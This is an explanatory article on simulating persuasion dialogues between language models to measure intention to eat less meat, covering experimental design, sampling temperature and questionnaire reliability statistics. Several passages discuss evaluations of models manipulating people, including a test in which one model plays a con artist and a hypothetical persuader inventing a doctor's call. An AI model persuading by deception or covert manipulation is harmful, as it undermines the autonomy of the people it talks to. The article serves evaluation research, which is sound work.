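# Simulating multi-round persuasion conversations with language models: measuring change in the intention to eat less meat

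## What a simulated persuasion conversation is

A simulated persuasion conversation is a written exchange between two language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers instruct one model to play a person and the other to change that person's mind. They question the model playing the person during the conversation to see whether its answers change. In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents*, Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues (2025) used the technique at the University of Mannheim to look for ways of encouraging people to eat less meat. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) later adapted it to test how persuasive fifteen models are.

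An invented example, set over lunch in a works canteen, gives the idea. The model doing the persuading is the Persuader. The other, the Recipient, has instructions to play a man of sixty who lives in the country, has little money and likes his meat. The Persuader opens: "The lentil stew is good today, and it's cheaper than the schnitzel. Why not try it once this week?" The Recipient replies that he is on his feet until five and stew won't get him through the afternoon. That makes one round, a message and a reply. Now the researchers' software steps outside the conversation and asks the Recipient how far it agrees, from 1 to 7, with the statement "I intend to eat less red meat." The answer is 2. Four rounds later, after some talk of blood pressure and a recipe for bean chilli, the software asks again and the answer is 3. That one-point rise is what the researchers are after. (The real questionnaire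 also asks about white meat and processed meat, and the researchers average the three answers.)

### How a model plays a person

Everything in that scene, including the 2 and the 3, is text that a model produced one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the basic job of a language model as predicting what is likely to come next, given the text so far. The model is a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. Developers fit this distribution to an enormous body of human writing. To produce a sentence, a computer draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

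Before the conversation starts, the researchers give the model its role by writing a prompt, a passage of instructions that includes a description of the man in the canteen. This description is called the persona. The model then produces the sort of thing such a man would say, because that is the most likely continuation of the text. The researchers can change the persona without retraining the model. If they change a few lines of the prompt, the same model plays a young woman with a good salary and a flat in the city.

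Shanahan and colleagues think a language model playing a character is more like an improvising actor than one who has studied the part. When a model is asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it does not settle on one. It produces answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the player has it generate the final reveal a second time, it sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, the Recipient may have no stored opinion of meat, such as a "2", for the questionnaire to uncover. The model may instead generate a number that suits the persona and the conversation up to that point.

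Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models before developers train them further to behave as helpful assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the first stage of training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that the later stage brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, a model playing the stubborn man in the canteen is playing a much less obliging character than its usual one. Ahnert and colleagues expected real people to be harder to persuade than their Recipients, because developers design conversational models to be accommodating.

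### Why repeated conversations differ, and how little

The model draws each token at random according to its probability, so two conversations from the same prompt can differ from the first word and end differently. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. If a token has probability p, the software raises p to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose three possible next words have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. At a temperature of 1, these stay the same. At 0.6, the default for the Llama models that Ahnert and colleagues used, they become roughly 86, 11 and 3 percent, so the most likely word is drawn more often. At temperatures above 1, the least likely words are drawn more often than they are at 1.

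This randomness makes it worth running the same conversation many times, and the Mannheim team ran 200 for each of two personas. But 200 runs of one persona are not equivalent to a sample of 200 people. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the Mannheim models, and 108 human participants to rate from 1 to 5 the ability of people in short sentences containing "even" or "only". The model answered every item 20 times at a temperature of 1. For the sentences with "only", the human ratings averaged 4.31, while the model gave a 5 every time. On a subset of the items, varying the temperature from 0 to 2 made hardly any difference.

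The formula for temperature makes that less surprising. If one answer has 99.99 percent of the probability and a single alternative has the rest, raising the temperature to 2 still leaves the first answer with about 99 percent. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of models answering surveys as members of demographic groups, reports more varied answers at high temperatures but also markedly more invalid ones.

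Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured this shortfall. They built 14,000 synthetic survey respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared the synthetic and real answers to 15 attitude questions. Real people with the same recorded attributes still disagree a great deal, but answers from repeated runs of the same persona varied only 12 percent as much.

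Both of these tests looked at single survey answers. In a conversation, small differences have several rounds to grow, and Ahnert and colleagues did find a wide spread of answers from their more stubborn persona. But that spread shows how differently lunch might go for one described man, and is weak evidence of how much men like him differ from one another.

### Attitude, intention and behaviour

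The man in the canteen could think eating less meat is a good idea, have no plans to do it, and order the schnitzel. His attitude is his evaluation of eating less meat, whether he finds it good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant. His intention is what he means to do, and his behaviour is what he orders. The Mannheim study takes these distinctions from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In that theory, a person's intention depends on their attitude, their sense of what others expect, and their confidence that they can make the change. The intention in turn predicts the behaviour.

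Intentions predict behaviour only modestly. Ahnert and colleagues cite earlier research in which intentions account, on average, for 28 percent of the variance in health behaviour, that is, of the differences between people in what they do. In a simulation, the researchers can ask the Recipient about its attitude and its intention, but it never eats anything, so the outcome they track is the stated intention.

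Studies of this kind often report correlations and shares of variance. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two sets of measurements follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no linear pattern. Squaring it gives the share of variance in one measurement that the other accounts for, so 28 percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53.

A rank correlation compares the order of scores and ignores their sizes, which helps when two tests use different units, such as questionnaire points and dollars. If three models score 0.2, 0.3 and 2.9 points on one test and 5, 40 and 41 dollars on the other, the rank correlation between the tests is a perfect +1, although the ordinary correlation is about 0.55.

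### Argument and manipulation

Dementaviciute and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean any deliberate attempt to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication. This includes rational persuasion, which openly engages the other party's reasoning with arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits that reasoning, for instance by planting a false belief. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. They write that in rational persuasion, a person changes position only if the evidence holds up under that person's own scrutiny.

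In the canteen example, the Persuader could tell the man that the stew costs less, which he can check against the price board, or it could invent a phone call from his doctor. Either message might move his answer from 2 to 3, and the new answer alone isn't enough to tell which message caused the change.

Akbulut and colleagues faced the same problem with human participants. They called their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because both honest and manipulative arguments can change minds. They counted manipulative moves separately and found that how often a model made them did not consistently predict how well it persuaded people. The size of a shift is therefore poor evidence of whether a model was manipulative.

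They also distinguish the harm manipulation does as a process, by undermining a person's ability to decide, from any harmful outcome it leads to. The phone call from the doctor would be harmful as a process but not in its outcome, at least for anyone who thinks the man would be better off with the stew. Dementaviciute and colleagues class the meat task as rational persuasion, but that describes the task the model receives, and an individual message can still contain a lie.

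### Where the method came from

The Mannheim study began as health psychology. Elena Wurth, one of its two lead authors, has been working since 2024 on a doctorate under the psychologist Jutta Mata about using language models to develop strategies for meat reduction. Wurth and Mata posted the paper with Georg Ahnert and Markus Strohmaier in April 2025. It appeared at a workshop in Copenhagen before they revised it that October.

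Vegetarians and vegans are well placed to question the habit of putting meat at the centre of every shared meal, but they risk looking preachy if they do, and many keep quiet. Bolderdijk and Cornelissen (2022), in *How do you know someone's vegan?*, recreated this situation in a laboratory. They invited vegetarians and vegans to a group discussion and passed round a petition asking supermarkets to stock more meat-free products. Three people working for the experimenters posed as participants and declined to sign before the real participants had their turn. Only 23 of the 44 real participants (52.3 percent) then signed. When the moderator mentioned that she had signed the petition herself, 38 of 45 signed.

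Bolderdijk and Cornelissen also compare the 52.3 percent with 88.6 percent in a private pilot. This comparison is less reliable because the pilot had only 22 people and recorded whether they said in private that they would sign, while the 52.3 percent reflects what people did in public. The evidence for the effect of the moderator's support is stronger because the experimenters randomly assigned participants to the two versions.

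Ahnert and colleagues wanted ways of talking about meat that persuade the listener without making the speaker disliked. Developing these with human participants at every stage takes money and effort, and it limits how many approaches a team can try and how varied the listeners can be. Simulation could be a cheap way to screen approaches first, so that only those that did well would be tested with human participants. All their simulations, across three models, took about 70 hours of computing on two specialised processors. The Recipient also rated how much it liked the Persuader, so that the screening could take dislike into account.

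The authors accurately called this "work in progress". They checked whether the simulated answers looked sensible compared with theory and earlier human data. Their next steps included instructing the Persuader to use one particular strategy, which a team must do before it can compare strategies.

### Why researchers on misuse took it up

People who study the misuse of AI instead want to know how good a given model is at changing minds, in case someone uses it for fraud or political deception. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing risks that include harmful manipulation, and new models come out all the time.

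Testing on people is slower and more expensive than simulation. Akbulut and colleagues needed nine studies and 10,101 participants to assess one model, Gemini 3 Pro, in three subject areas and three countries. Testing fifteen models at the same scale would take about 150,000 people. Dementaviciute and colleagues used 80 conversations per model in their version of the meat test.

Ethics also limits what researchers can test on people. No review board should let a researcher measure how well a model defrauds pensioners by letting it defraud real ones. Akbulut and colleagues call inducing real harm in an experiment indefensible, and they used mild stand-ins instead. Simulating the victim removes this problem. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model plays a con artist and tries to persuade another model to give it an imaginary 100 dollars. A review of the field, *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026),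 counts 30 fully automated methods across 27 papers and gives cost, speed and ethics as the reasons for using them.

Some researchers question using simulated users in place of people. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) grant that full simulation allows controlled measurement, but they point out that it assumes language models adequately model human thinking, which they describe as widely disputed. Akbulut and colleagues go further and argue that manipulation succeeds only if a human being changes their view, so a test with simulated users can be no better than the simulation.

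This objection matters more for the second use of the method than for the first. In the Mannheim plan, a way of talking that works only on software would fail when the team tried it on people, and some effort would be wasted. A researcher who simulates a fraud because nobody may run it for real can't do that check. The closest substitute is a human trial of something milder, but someone then has to argue that its result also applies to the fraud.

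## Running the conversation round by round

In the study by Ahnert and colleagues, the Persuader speaks first and the conversation lasts five rounds, so each side writes five messages. A program runs the conversation by sending a series of requests to a language model, and it decides what text goes into each one. The model retains no information between requests, so anything the program leaves out of a request can't influence the answer.

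### The steps of one round

In the third round of the canteen conversation, the program would do the following:

1. It gives the Persuader the transcript so far and asks for private notes: which emotions the conversation has evoked, which core values it has challenged or supported, and which questions or doubts remain.
2. It asks the Persuader for its next message, based on its instructions, the transcript and its notes.
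3. It gives the Recipient the transcript, now one message longer, and asks for private notes on the same points.
4. It puts the questionnaire to the Recipient ten times, each time independently.
5. It asks the Recipient for a reply, based on the persona, the transcript and the Recipient's own notes.

Neither side sees the other's notes. If the man writes in his notes that talk of blood pressure worries him but tells his colleague he feels fine, the Persuader sees only "I feel fine".

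In the canteen example, the man answered the questionnaire after replying to the Persuader. Here the questionnaire comes before the reply, but still after the Persuader's opening message. If the remark about cheap stew has already moved the man from 2 to 3, the study records 3 as his starting point. Dementaviciute and colleagues calculate the change from round one to round five, so their score leaves out any effect of the opening message.

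Ahnert and colleagues tell the Persuader to talk the Recipient into eating less meat, and they tell the Recipient to adopt its persona. They do not specify in the paper whether the Persuader also gets a description of the Recipient. This could matter a good deal, because a Persuader that already knows the man has little money can open with the price of the stew instead of first having to learn about his finances from his replies. The team published its prompts along with its code, and anyone repeating the study should check them for this detail before comparing results.

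### Keeping the questionnaire out of the conversation

After the Recipient answers the questionnaire, the program removes the questions and answers from every later prompt so that the measurement doesn't change the conversation. The Mannheim team describes this as letting the agents "forget".

The questions could change the conversation because they contain ideas of their own. One asks how much the respondent feels health experts want them to eat less meat. Another asks whether the other person tried to pressure them about their diet. If these questions stayed in the prompt, the man in the canteen might start complaining about pressure, or bring up doctors when nobody had mentioned them, and the Persuader would then respond to that.

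Leaving earlier answers in the conversation could also distort the scores. A language model tends to continue a text consistently, so a "2" in round one makes another "2" more likely in round two. The scores might then stay flat even though the conversation would otherwise have changed them. Psychologists have the same worry about people who answer the same questions several times, but they can't remove the earlier answers from their participants' memory.

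By contrast, the Recipient in *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) gives a score as part of every reply, and the program feeds those scores back to it in later rounds. Neither team tried both arrangements, so the effect of letting the model see its earlier scores is still unknown.

### The settings

Ahnert and colleagues ran 200 conversations with each of two personas, one easy to persuade and one hard. They used three of Meta's Llama models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Anyone can download these models, which makes it easier for other teams to repeat the study. The main results come from the 70B model, and comparing it with the smaller two shows how much model size affects the results.

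At the default temperature of 0.6, the Recipient may answer the same questionnaire slightly differently each time, so the team averaged ten sets of answers at each point. This reduces random variation in the answers, but not in the conversation itself. If the Persuader happened to open badly, all ten sets would reflect that, and only averaging over more conversations would reduce the effect.

For the questionnaire, the program restricted the model to the valid answer options. Without this restriction, a small model asked for a number from 1 to 7 may write a paragraph instead. The restriction guarantees a usable number, but that number may still not be a sensible answer.

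The repeated questionnaires also account for most of the requests. If each questionnaire takes a single request, a round needs 14: two for notes, two for messages and ten for the questionnaire. That makes 70 requests per conversation and 28,000 for 400 conversations. The team saved time with prefix caching, which stores the computation for text that several requests share, so the model doesn't have to process the same transcript from scratch ten times. The simulations still took about 70 hours on two Nvidia H100 processors. A team that only wants to measure the overall change can save more time by giving the questionnaire only in the first and last rounds, but it won't see how the answers changed in between.

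### One model on both sides, or a fixed Recipient

In the Mannheim study, the same model played both the Persuader and the Recipient. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare strategies for talking about meat, because when only the strategy changes, a difference in the results probably comes from the strategy.

Having each model play its own Recipient works badly for comparing models. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that the score then mixes a model's persuasiveness with its own resistance. This can reverse a ranking, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the shift in a conversation is the Persuader's strength minus the Recipient's resistance. Model A has a strength of 2.0 and a resistance of 1.5, and model B has a strength of 1.0 and a resistance of 0.2. When each talks to itself, A produces a shift of 0.5 and B a shift of 0.8, so B looks more persuasive. Against a common Recipient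 with a resistance of 0.5, A produces a shift of 1.5 and B only 0.5.

Language models differ a lot in how easily they are persuaded. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, kept DeepSeek-R1 as the Persuader and varied the Recipient. After a single persuasive message, average support for the claim under discussion rose by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale with Llama 3.1 8B as the Recipient, by 0.71 with Qwen2.5 7B and by 1.48 with Mistral 7B.

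The Mannheim team's comparison of model sizes has this weakness. When the 3B model gives different results from the 70B model, the cause could be a weaker Persuader, a different Recipient or both.

Dementaviciute and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the Recipient for all fifteen models they compared, which did not include GPT-4.1-mini itself. They used a date-stamped version so that every Persuader would face the same model.

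A fixed Recipient also has drawbacks. The test measures only how well a model persuades GPT-4.1-mini, and if that Recipient is too easy to persuade, several strong Persuaders may bring it close to the top of the scale, where the test can't distinguish between them. To see whether the choice of Recipient mattered, the team repeated two of its other persuasion tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the Recipient, using twenty items for each. The rank correlations with the original results were 0.77 and 0.83, so the order of the models mostly held. The meat test was not repeated, and its ranking could depend more heavily on the Recipient.

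A third option is to pair every model with every other. Bozdag and colleagues did this and averaged each model's results separately for each role. One average measures how well the model persuades, and the other how easily it is persuaded. Both depend on which models take part, but not on any single opponent. The main obstacle is the number of conversations required. Fifteen models make 225 pairings, counting each model paired with itself. At 80 conversations per pairing, the total is 18,000, compared with 1,200 for a fixed recipient. For most teams, a fixed recipient with a second one as a check seems the better choice.

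### Who opens and how the conversation ends

In both comparison frameworks, the Recipient speaks first. The program gives it a claim, for instance that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and it states its opinion and gives a score. Bozdag and colleagues tell the Recipient to be "a sensible AI agent", and Cheng and You tell it to be a fully rational one that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Neither framework gives the Recipient a life story to play.

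This gives a score from before any persuasion, which the Mannheim procedure lacks. Bozdag and colleagues also reuse the same opening statement and score when different Persuaders argue for the same claim, so that no Persuader gets an easier start. Starting this way makes the conversation somewhat less realistic, because people at lunch don't usually state and rate their position on meat before a colleague has said anything.

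In the longer version of their framework, the Persuader can then send up to four messages. The conversation ends early if the Recipient reaches 5 on the five-point scale, since the score can't rise any further. In either case, the program finishes by restating the claim and asking for a final decision.

In one conversation, that last step revealed that the two models had been agreeing about a different claim. Claude 3 Haiku had to convince Llama 3.3 70B that a watched pot never boils, but soon retreated to the more defensible view that the wait only feels longer. Llama agreed with that, and its score rose to "completely support". When the program restated the original claim, the score dropped to "completely oppose".

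Something similar could happen in the lunch conversation if the Persuader drifted from arguing for eating less meat to arguing for buying better meat. The Mannheim questionnaire offers some protection against this, because each of its three intention statements is explicitly about eating less of one kind of meat.

### How many rounds

Longer conversations can produce much larger shifts. Cheng and You compared one persuasive message with three, using Llama 3.1 8B as the Recipient. The average gain rose from 0.23 to 1.27 points with DeepSeek-R1 as the Persuader, and from 0.06 to 0.62 with GPT-4o. The extra rounds also made it easier to tell the seven Persuaders apart, since their gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.23 after one message and from 0.23 to 1.27 after three.

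Some of that difference may come from the instructions rather than the number of rounds, because the three-round prompt also includes an instruction for the Persuader to plan what it reveals over time. The effect of adding rounds also depends on the Recipient. Mistral 7B moved by 1.48 points after one message from DeepSeek-R1 and by only 1.81 after three.

Bozdag and colleagues found that most Persuaders had the greatest influence with their first two messages, which seems to favour short conversations. But when a Recipient reached 5, the top of the scale, the conversation stopped and the team filled in the remaining turns with 5s. The Recipients who were easiest to persuade could therefore add nothing to the later gains.

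In the Mannheim study, the hard-to-persuade Recipient's intention was still rising in round five with the 70B model, which Ahnert and colleagues took as a reason to run longer conversations in future. No single number of rounds will suit every study, so it is sensible to run a few long conversations first, see where the scores level off, and use that length for every Persuader.

### Reflection, setting and message length

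In the Mannheim procedure, the Recipient writes private notes before it answers anything, which lets it connect the Persuader's message with its persona. A Recipient playing a man who values tradition may note that the bean chilli threatens Sunday lunch, and that note then shapes both its scores and its reply. But asking the Recipient which values a message has challenged could also steer it towards finding a conflict, perhaps where it would otherwise have found none. The Mannheim team did not report runs without the notes, so the effect of the notes is unknown.

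The order of the steps also matters, because a model writes from beginning to end and each part can influence only what comes after it. Cheng and You also ask their Recipient for private reasoning, but their format puts the score first, so in a reply that follows it, the reasoning can justify the score but can't help produce it. In the framework of Bozdag and colleagues, the score follows the public reply. A Recipient that has just written something polite about the other side's argument may then pick a higher number to match. The Mannheim order of notes, questionnaire and then reply avoids both problems.

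Dementaviciute and colleagues set half of their conversations at a canteen lunch and half in a social media thread. Using two settings makes it less likely that a model scores well only because it is good at mealtime small talk. However, they pooled the settings into one score, so readers can't tell from it whether a model that does well at lunch also does well online. A team interested in shared meals, like the Mannheim researchers, has more reason to use only the canteen setting.

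Researchers also have to decide whether to tell the Recipient to resist. Without that instruction, the Recipient accepted almost every request in another test by Dementaviciute and colleagues. Their meat test omits the instruction and relies on the personas instead.

Poor choices about message format and length can spoil a study. Bozdag and colleagues found that reminding the Recipient of the required format at every turn produced more usable conversations. Dementaviciute and colleagues limited each message in a debate test to 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and got an unreliable ranking of models. When they regenerated the answers without the limit, the ranking was much more stable and had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the old one. Token limits particularly affect models that reason before they answer, because they can use up the allowance before finishing the message.

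## Asking the simulated recipient what it intends to do

The questionnaire that interrupts the canteen conversation comes largely from earlier research with people. Ahnert and colleagues list 53 questions. The study's main result comes from three of them, the statement "I intend to eat less red meat" and its counterparts for white and processed meat. Most of the others cover the factors that shape an intention according to the Theory of Planned Behavior, or the Recipient's opinion of the Persuader.

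### From the theory to the questions

Ajzen traces an intention back to three kinds of belief. Beliefs about what a behaviour will lead to, such as the canteen man's possible belief that lentils will leave him hungry by three o'clock, form his attitude. His beliefs about what his wife and workmates expect of him form the subjective norm, the social pressure he feels. His beliefs about what would help or hinder him, such as whether he can cook anything without meat, form his perceived behavioural control.

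In *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire*, Ajzen tells researchers to define the behaviour exactly before writing any questions. His example is 20 minutes of exercise, three times a week, over the next three months. He then asks for five or six questions on each of the theory's components, all about that same behaviour.

The Mannheim questionnaire is less specific. Its questions about norms and control refer to the next year, but its three intention statements specify neither a period nor how much less meat to eat. A Recipient that intends to skip one sausage a week and one that intends to give up sausages could both answer 7.

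| Scale | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 4 | A rating between "pleasant" and "unpleasant" |
| Intention | 3 | "I intend to eat less red meat." |
| Subjective norms | 4 | How much the Recipient's family wants it to eat less meat |
| Perceived control | 2 | How capable the Recipient feels of eating less meat |
| Social closeness | 7 | "I would like to have lunch with the other person sometime." |
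| Social attractiveness | 7 | How trustworthy, friendly or likeable the Persuader seems |
| Threat to freedom | 4 | "The person tried to pressure me regarding my diet." |
| Meat attachment | 20 | "A good steak is without comparison." |

The attitude and norm questions come from work by Berndsen and Van Der Pligt (2005) on how people see the risks of meat, and the control questions come from a study by Wyker and Davison (2010) of young adults and plant-based diets. The closeness questions come from *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008), which found that people who had gone along with a questionable task disliked someone who refused it on principle. A vegetarian eating with meat eaters is in a similar position to the person who refused. The attractiveness questions come from Thürmer and McCrea (2023), and the threat questions come from research on reactance, which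 is people's resistance when they feel someone is taking a choice away from them.

The Mannheim team cites Graça, Calheiros and Oliveira (2015), *Attached to meat*, for its intention statements, but that study worded its questions differently. It asked people whether, in the next six months, they intended to reduce their meat consumption, avoid meat or follow a plant-based diet. The statements about kinds of meat resemble a shortened scale that Pabian, Hudders and colleagues (2020) used in *Ninety Minutes to Reduce One's Intention to Eat Meat* to test the effect of a documentary on 47 young people in Belgium. Pabian and colleagues wrote that their short version needed further validation. Similar questions have therefore been used with people, but little evidence supports this exact wording.

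### Scoring one set of answers

Suppose the man answers 3 for white meat, 2 for red and 4 for processed. His intention score is the mean of the three answers, which is 3. If he scores 3 on eight of the round's ten questionnaires and 3.33 on the other two, his score for the round is the mean of all ten, which is 3.07.

The average can hide differences that a nutritionist would care about. A Recipient that plans to replace beef with chicken might answer 1 for white meat, 6 for red and 5 for processed, which gives a score of 4, the same as a Recipient that answers 4 to all three questions. Anyone using this scale should therefore also report the three answers separately.

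The questionnaire's attitude questions list the favourable word first in each pair, so if 1 stands for "pleasant" and 7 for "unpleasant", a low number means a good opinion. The researcher then has to subtract each answer from 8 before averaging, or attitude and intention will appear to move in opposite directions.

### Cronbach's alpha

Averaging three answers makes sense only if the three questions measure roughly the same thing. Psychologists usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, a number that is close to 1 when people who score high on one question also score high on the others. For a scale of k questions,

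α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single questions / variance of the total score).

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores on the questions rise and fall together, the variance of the total score is much larger than the sum of the questions' variances, and alpha is high.

For example, one Recipient might answer 1, 2 and 3 for white, red and processed meat, a second 4, 4 and 1, and a third 7, 6 and 5. The variances of the three questions are 9, 4 and 4, which add up to 17. The Recipients' totals are 6, 9 and 18, with a variance of 39. Alpha is therefore 1.5 × (1 − 17/39), or .85. If each Recipient had given the same answer to all three questions (1, 1, 1; 4, 4, 4; 7, 7, 7), alpha would be 1.

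The first result happens to equal the human figure that Ahnert and colleagues give for the intention scale. Their simulated Recipients come much closer to the second:

| Scale | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Llama 3B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | .99 | .97 | .92 | .86 |
| Intention | .99 | .93 | .88 | .85 |
| Subjective norms | .76 | .59 | .78 | .75 |
| Perceived control | .70 | .66 | .68 | .70 |
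| Social attractiveness | .98 | .93 | .96 | .91 |
| Social closeness | .98 | .94 | .82 | .91 |
| Threat to freedom | .93 | .87 | .60 | .84 |
| Meat attachment | .99 | .98 | .71 | .92 |

The Mannheim team interprets the high alpha values as excellent reliability and the smaller models' lower values as a loss of coherence. But for intention, the smallest model's alpha is the closest to people's, so a higher alpha isn't automatically better. This doesn't make the smallest model the best simulator, because random answering also lowers alpha.

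For three questions, an alpha of .85 corresponds to an average correlation between questions of about .65, and an alpha of .99 to one of about .97. Pabian and colleagues report correlations between .48 and .74 before their participants watched the film. Some of those people evidently meant to cut down on one kind of meat and keep eating another, which rarely happens with the 70B model.

People can also give very consistent answers. In *Framing and Tailoring Prefactual Messages to Reduce Red Meat Consumption*, three questions about how often participants intended to eat red and processed meat had an alpha of .97. An alpha of .99 is therefore unusual, but it does not prove that the answers are artificial.

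Panayides warns in *Coefficient Alpha* that people commonly misread a higher alpha as always meaning a better scale, and a high alpha as showing that a scale measures a single thing. Graça and colleagues' meat attachment scale is a good example of the second problem. It had an alpha of .92 even though they found four distinct components in it, including the pleasure of eating meat and a feeling of being entitled to it. They also dropped four of their 20 trial questions because these fitted poorly, whereas the Mannheim questionnaire uses all 20.

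The appendix of the Mannheim paper lists four questions on norms, about friends, family, health experts and colleagues, but the reliability table counts two. This discrepancy matters because alpha depends on the number of questions as well as on how strongly they correlate, as *On the Behavior of the Reliability Index Coefficient Alpha and its Variance* explains. An alpha of .76 corresponds to an average correlation of .61 with two questions, but only .44 with four. The table may also be comparing different questions, because the human figure of .75 comes from Wyker and Davison, while the appendix credits the wording to Berndsen and Van Der Pligt.

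A modest alpha would be reasonable here anyway, because the man in the canteen could easily think that health experts want him to eat less meat and that his friends don't care.

### A correlation of .96

Ahnert and colleagues also checked whether the scales correlate as theory predicts. Scales for closely linked ideas should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and scales for more distinct ideas should correlate less (discriminant validity). Attitude and intention correlated at .96, while perceived control and subjective norms correlated at .52. The team took this difference as support for both kinds of validity.

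In people, the link between attitude and intention is much weaker. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices* (McDermott, Oliver and colleagues, 2015) combined 43 studies of choices such as eating fruit or avoiding soft drinks. Intention correlated on average at .54 with attitude, .42 with perceived control and .37 with subjective norms. At .54, attitude accounts for 29 percent of the variance in intention. At .96, it accounts for 92 percent, which leaves almost no room for someone who thinks eating less meat is a good idea but has no plans to do it.

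Much of the .96 could come from the choice of Recipients. The Mannheim team appears to have calculated the correlations over its easy and hard personas together. Suppose the easy persona averages 6 on both attitude and intention, and the hard one averages 2 on both. Suppose also that within each persona, both scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated to each other.

Now pool equal numbers of the two. The overall average is 4, and each persona sits 2 points away from it on both scales. That gap contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the variance of each scale, and also 4 to the covariance, the measure of how far the two scales vary together. The spread within the personas adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

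4 / (4 + 0.25) = .94.

A correlation of .94 between attitude and intention can therefore appear even if the two are uncorrelated within each persona. Ahnert and colleagues described correlations this high as uncommon in human data and suggested that the polarised personas might be inflating them. Calculating the correlation separately for each persona would avoid this problem and needs no new simulations.

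The same problem can affect alpha. If three questions correlate at .94 only because of the gap between the personas, the formula gives an alpha of .98. This would fit the low alphas for norms and control, where the two personas gave similar answers. But it doesn't explain the scales for rating the Persuader, which still reached .98 even though the personas differed little on them too.

Ahnert and colleagues count social attractiveness and closeness among the scales that should correlate with attitude and intention. This could undermine their plan to screen out arguments that make the speaker disliked, because the plan works only if the Recipient can be persuaded by someone it comes to like less. If a Recipient that becomes keener on the stew always likes the colleague more too, the simulation can't identify an argument that works but harms a friendship.

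A relationship that agrees with theory may also come from the model's training, since psychology textbooks are full of such relationships. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a 68-question survey in the roles of real Lithuanian employees. They looked for indirect effects, in which one attitude influences an outcome through another. The simulated answers showed a significant effect on four of seven such paths where the human data showed none. Agreement with theory is therefore weaker evidence for a simulated Recipient than for a new questionnaire tried on people.

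### Averages that match people

The other main check in the Mannheim study compared the simulation's average scores with published averages from people. Most scales scored somewhat higher in the simulation, attitude scored slightly lower, and norms differed the most. Overall, the simulated averages were close to the published ones. Ahnert and colleagues had only the published averages for comparison and described the result as preliminary.

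The Recipients' average can match the human average even if none of them resembles a typical person. In the example above, the personas score 6 and 2 on intention, for an average of 4. Pabian and colleagues found an average of 2.82 before the film on a scale from 0 to 6, which becomes 3.82 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the simulated average is off by less than 0.2 points. But the standard deviation among the human participants was 1.31. If their scores followed a bell curve, about two thirds would lie between 2.5 and 5.1, and both personas would fall outside that range.

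The match also depends on how many conversations the researchers run with each persona. With 300 easy and 100 hard Recipients instead of equal numbers, the average in this example would rise to 5, even though no Recipient changed its answers. The choice of personas matters too. Pabian and colleagues recruited participants between 19 and 32 who ate meat almost every day, and neither a 60-year-old man from the countryside nor a progressive young woman represents that group.

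Even comparing the spread would help. In the example, the pooled standard deviation is about 2.1, well above the 1.31 in people, which would reveal the two extremes. Comparing the full distributions would be better, but it requires the original human answers.

### Faults of models as survey respondents

Simulated answers are often too uniform, which can happen within a single questionnaire as well as between respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured how much each respondent's answers varied from question to question and found a standard deviation of 1.19 for people and 0.79 for the models. They point out that such over-coherent answers make alpha higher than the human data would justify.

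In the Mannheim study, answers were most uniform on the norm questions, where both personas reported similarly low pressure to eat less meat. The personas describe age, income, values and personality, but no friends or relatives, so the model has little information for answering questions about what the Recipient's family wants.

Small changes in wording can also change the answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that models' answers to World Values Survey questions sometimes changed with the capitalisation of "God" or the spelling of "organisation". The models also consistently preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important". Wording affects people's answers too, but few people would answer differently because of British spelling.

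The order of the answer options can matter even more. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reports that reversing the options shifted average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, in a small model with 3.5 billion parameters. That would be 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7, more than the man in the canteen moved in four rounds of conversation.

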